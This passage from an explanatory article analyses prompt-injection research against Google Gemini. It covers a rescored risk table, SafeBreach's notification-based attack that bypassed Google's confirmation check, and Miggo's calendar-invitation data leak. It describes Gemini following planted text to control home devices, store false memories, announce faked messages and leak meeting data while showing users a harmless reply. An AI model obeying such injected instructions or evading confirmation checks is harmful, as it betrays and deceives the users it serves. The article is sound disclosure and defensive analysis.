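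The remaining two defences are isolation between agents and a ban on one agent launching another. The original attacks had bypassed similar rules in Gemini, but the proposed ban would also require confirmation when a single agent used several tools in a row.

The researchers then rescored the likelihood of an attack on the same scale as before:

| Factor | Original score for the window | Score with the defences | What the attacker would now need |
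|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 1 | A cluster of graphics processors |
| Expertise | 2 | 1 | Doctoral-level skills in AI |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | 3 | No particular timing |
| Knowledge of the target | 2 | 0 | Details of how the defences work |
| Preparation time | 3 | 0 | Several months |
| User interaction | 2 | 2 | Something the victim does often |

The new mean is (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17, down from 2.5, which lowers the attacks' likelihood rating from "very likely" to "unlikely". No outcome is now rated above medium. The window, the Zoom call and the leaks of emails and meetings are medium, and the boiler and the lights are low.

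The researchers assigned these scores by judgement, without building the defences or trying to break them, and the result is sensitive to small changes in the scores. The "unlikely" band ends at 1.2, so one extra point on any factor would raise the mean to 1.33, or "moderately likely", and the window and the Zoom call would go back up to high.

The researchers also gave the same six scores to every type of attack, although they list all five defences against attacks on home devices and phone apps and only one against an agent that misuses its own tools, as when the Calendar agent deleted an event. It is hard to see why these attacks would be equally difficult to carry out.

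### Notifications instead of invitations

Yair's follow-up research, which SafeBreach published on 3 June 2026, tested the defences Google had deployed. According to SafeBreach, Yair first tried the old delayed command and Gemini refused every time, so Google's fixes had stopped the 2025 technique, at least in the form Yair tried. Yair then got past the fixes with a method called Fake Context Alignment, which made Google's safety check interpret the user's "yes" differently from how the user meant it.

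The planted text now arrived in a message notification instead of an invitation. On Android, Gemini's Utilities agent can read notifications aloud, including those from WhatsApp, Slack, Signal and ordinary text messages. An attacker needed only a way to message the victim, so Wen's objection about calendar settings no longer applied. Like the 2025 phone attacks, this one worked only on Android, as The Hacker News points out.

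SafeBreach reports that "almost all" of the earlier outcomes returned. Gemini could again operate connected windows, lights and a boiler. It could open web pages, which let an attacker estimate the phone's location or start a download. It could also put the victim on a live Zoom call, even though Google's link checks were in place by then. Spam, phishing and abusive messages were also possible.

### Whether data leaks returned

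SafeBreach does not list data exfiltration among the restored outcomes. eWeek's *WhatsApp Messages on Android Expose New Gemini AI Security Risk* says that Gemini "quietly exfiltrates your data", but this seems to be a mistake. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* mentions leaked emails only when describing the 2025 attacks.

One of Google's fixes may explain why SafeBreach's list doesn't include data leaks. The 2025 leaks had worked by putting private text into a web address, and Yair found that Gemini wouldn't open a link with extra data attached, even if it led to a trusted site. But SafeBreach introduces its list as examples, so the omission doesn't prove that a leak was impossible. The list also leaves out deleting calendar events, which Yair may not have tried again.

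### False memories, recurring actions and faked messages

The follow-up also produced outcomes the team had not achieved in 2025. In one demonstration, Gemini saved a false name for the user, "Danny", to its long-term memory. This memory is tied to the user's account, so text planted through a phone could affect what Gemini does on a tablet, a computer or a smart speaker. Rehberger had already planted false memories in Gemini, so this type of harm was new only to the team's own experiments, although SafeBreach describes it as entirely new.

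In another demonstration, Gemini set up a recurring task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m. This is more worrying than a wrong name because the task would regularly bring new messages, some perhaps from the attacker, into Gemini's context. The 2025 attacks started only after the victim asked about meetings or emails. SafeBreach showed that Gemini would create the task but did not report using it to launch a second attack.

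Yair also made Gemini announce messages that nobody had sent. In SafeBreach's example, Gemini tells the user that a manager wants some research documents uploaded to a Google Drive folder. The attacker doesn't have to know who the manager is, because Gemini can take a real sender's name from the other notifications. The victim could still leak data by uploading the documents, and no link check would be involved.

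The demonstrations show what Gemini said, but Yair did not test how many people would believe it. SafeBreach argues that victims are "highly likely" to comply, especially when they are driving and can't look at the screen. That is plausible, since people have little reason to doubt an assistant that is reading out their messages, though someone asked to hand over confidential files might well call the manager first.

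### How the follow-up compares with the estimate

Yair worked by trial and error from outside Google's system, and SafeBreach mentions no special equipment. His attack is some evidence against the assumption that getting past good defences would take a cluster of graphics processors and inside knowledge.

Ordinary equipment scores 3 on the paper's scale. A cautious assumption is that the attack needed an expert (1) and up to a year of preparation (0). With unlimited opportunity (3), a contact detail for the victim (2) and an everyday request from the user (2), the six scores would average 11/6, or about 1.83. That counts as "likely" and would make the Zoom call a very high risk instead of a medium one.

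This suggests that the researchers overestimated the effort a determined attacker would need against several layers of protection. It doesn't refute their estimate, because Google's defences differed from the five in the paper. A strict rule against launching agents after reading outside content might have worked.

### The second round of fixes

Yair reported the new attacks to Google on 17 August 2025, the same month as the Las Vegas talks. On 14 November, 89 days later, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated them. SafeBreach then waited more than six months to publish. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used the technique in a real attack, and noted that users didn't need to update anything because the fix was on Google's servers. Users who want more protection can disconnect Utilities and also withdraw the Google app's permission to read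 notifications.

Yair doubts that such filters will be enough. In the SafeBreach report, he argues that the basic design is flawed because one model handles both the conversation with the user and the instructions from the system behind it, so an attacker only has to look legitimate. A better classifier doesn't change that design, but the updated one may still stop many attacks, and Yair reports no successful attack on it.

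The follow-up appears to be the latest public test of planted text against Gemini's smart-home controls. Yair ran it before the November update, so it can't show whether an attacker could still open the windows or turn on the boiler.

### A second leak through Google Calendar

In January 2026, the security company Miggo reported another way to leak data about private meetings through a calendar invitation. Google had fixed the flaw by 19 January, when SiliconANGLE covered the finding in *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026).

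The attacker planted instructions for Gemini in the invitation's description, whereas the 2025 attacks had used the title. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, Gemini followed them when the victim asked an ordinary question about their schedule. It wrote a summary of the victim's meetings, including private ones, into a new calendar event that the attacker could read, and showed the victim only a harmless answer.

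The victim had to ask about their calendar, although SecurityWeek describes this attack as happening "without user interaction". It is closer to the "half a click" of the 2025 attacks, but it didn't need a second message such as "thanks". According to Information Security Buzz, other users in many companies could see the new events. A colleague could therefore carry out this attack more easily than an outsider, who would need some way to view the event.

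Miggo's finding is separate from Yair's but relevant to the same fixes. The data left through Google Calendar, so a defence that checks web links would have had no link to inspect. Miggo also said the planted text looked like a request any user might make, which makes it hard for a classifier to detect. It isn't clear whether Miggo ran its tests before or after Google's 2025 updates, so the finding doesn't prove that those updates failed. It does show that attackers who got in through a calendar invitation, as Yair and his colleagues did, had more than one way to get data out.

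Google now describes the problem more cautiously. In its 2025 statement, Google said it had "fixed these issues". In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) wrote for Google's AI security team that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

Gavish describes a repeating process in which Google's staff collect new attacks from their own testing, outside researchers and public reports, then generate variations to retrain the classifiers. Retraining takes time, so they can first change the rules on confirmations, links and chains of tools. They measure each improvement by simulating attacks with and without it. Gavish reports that attacks now succeed less often, but gives no success rates.

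### How common real attacks are

When the original research came out, Wen told WIRED that real-world prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare". Wen acknowledged that the problem would be around for a while but thought "multilayered" defences could reach a point where ordinary users didn't have to worry about it much. Nassi was less reassured and said companies were adding language models to their products faster than they were adding security. In the paper, the researchers argued that such products were more vulnerable to promptware than to traditional attacks on a program's memory.

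Wen and Nassi could both be right, because Wen was talking about how often criminals try these attacks and Nassi about how well prepared companies are for them. Attacks can be rare simply because criminals have easier ways to make money, and that can change quickly.

In April 2026, Google reported that its researchers had searched Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injection. They used Gemini to sort the results and then checked them by hand. Many of the instructions they found were pranks, attempts to promote a business or requests for AI systems to stay away. A small number aimed to steal data, and others told an AI system to delete the files on a user's computer, though the researchers thought these were unlikely to work. They saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published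 in 2025.

That broadly supports Wen, but the number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The researchers did not publish the underlying counts, so the rise could be from a very low level. They still expect attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI assistants can now do more for an attacker and AI agents make attacks cheaper to run.

The scan also covered only public web pages. An invitation, email or text message sent to one person would never appear in Common Crawl, so the figures are weak evidence of how often anyone tries the kind of attack that Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated.
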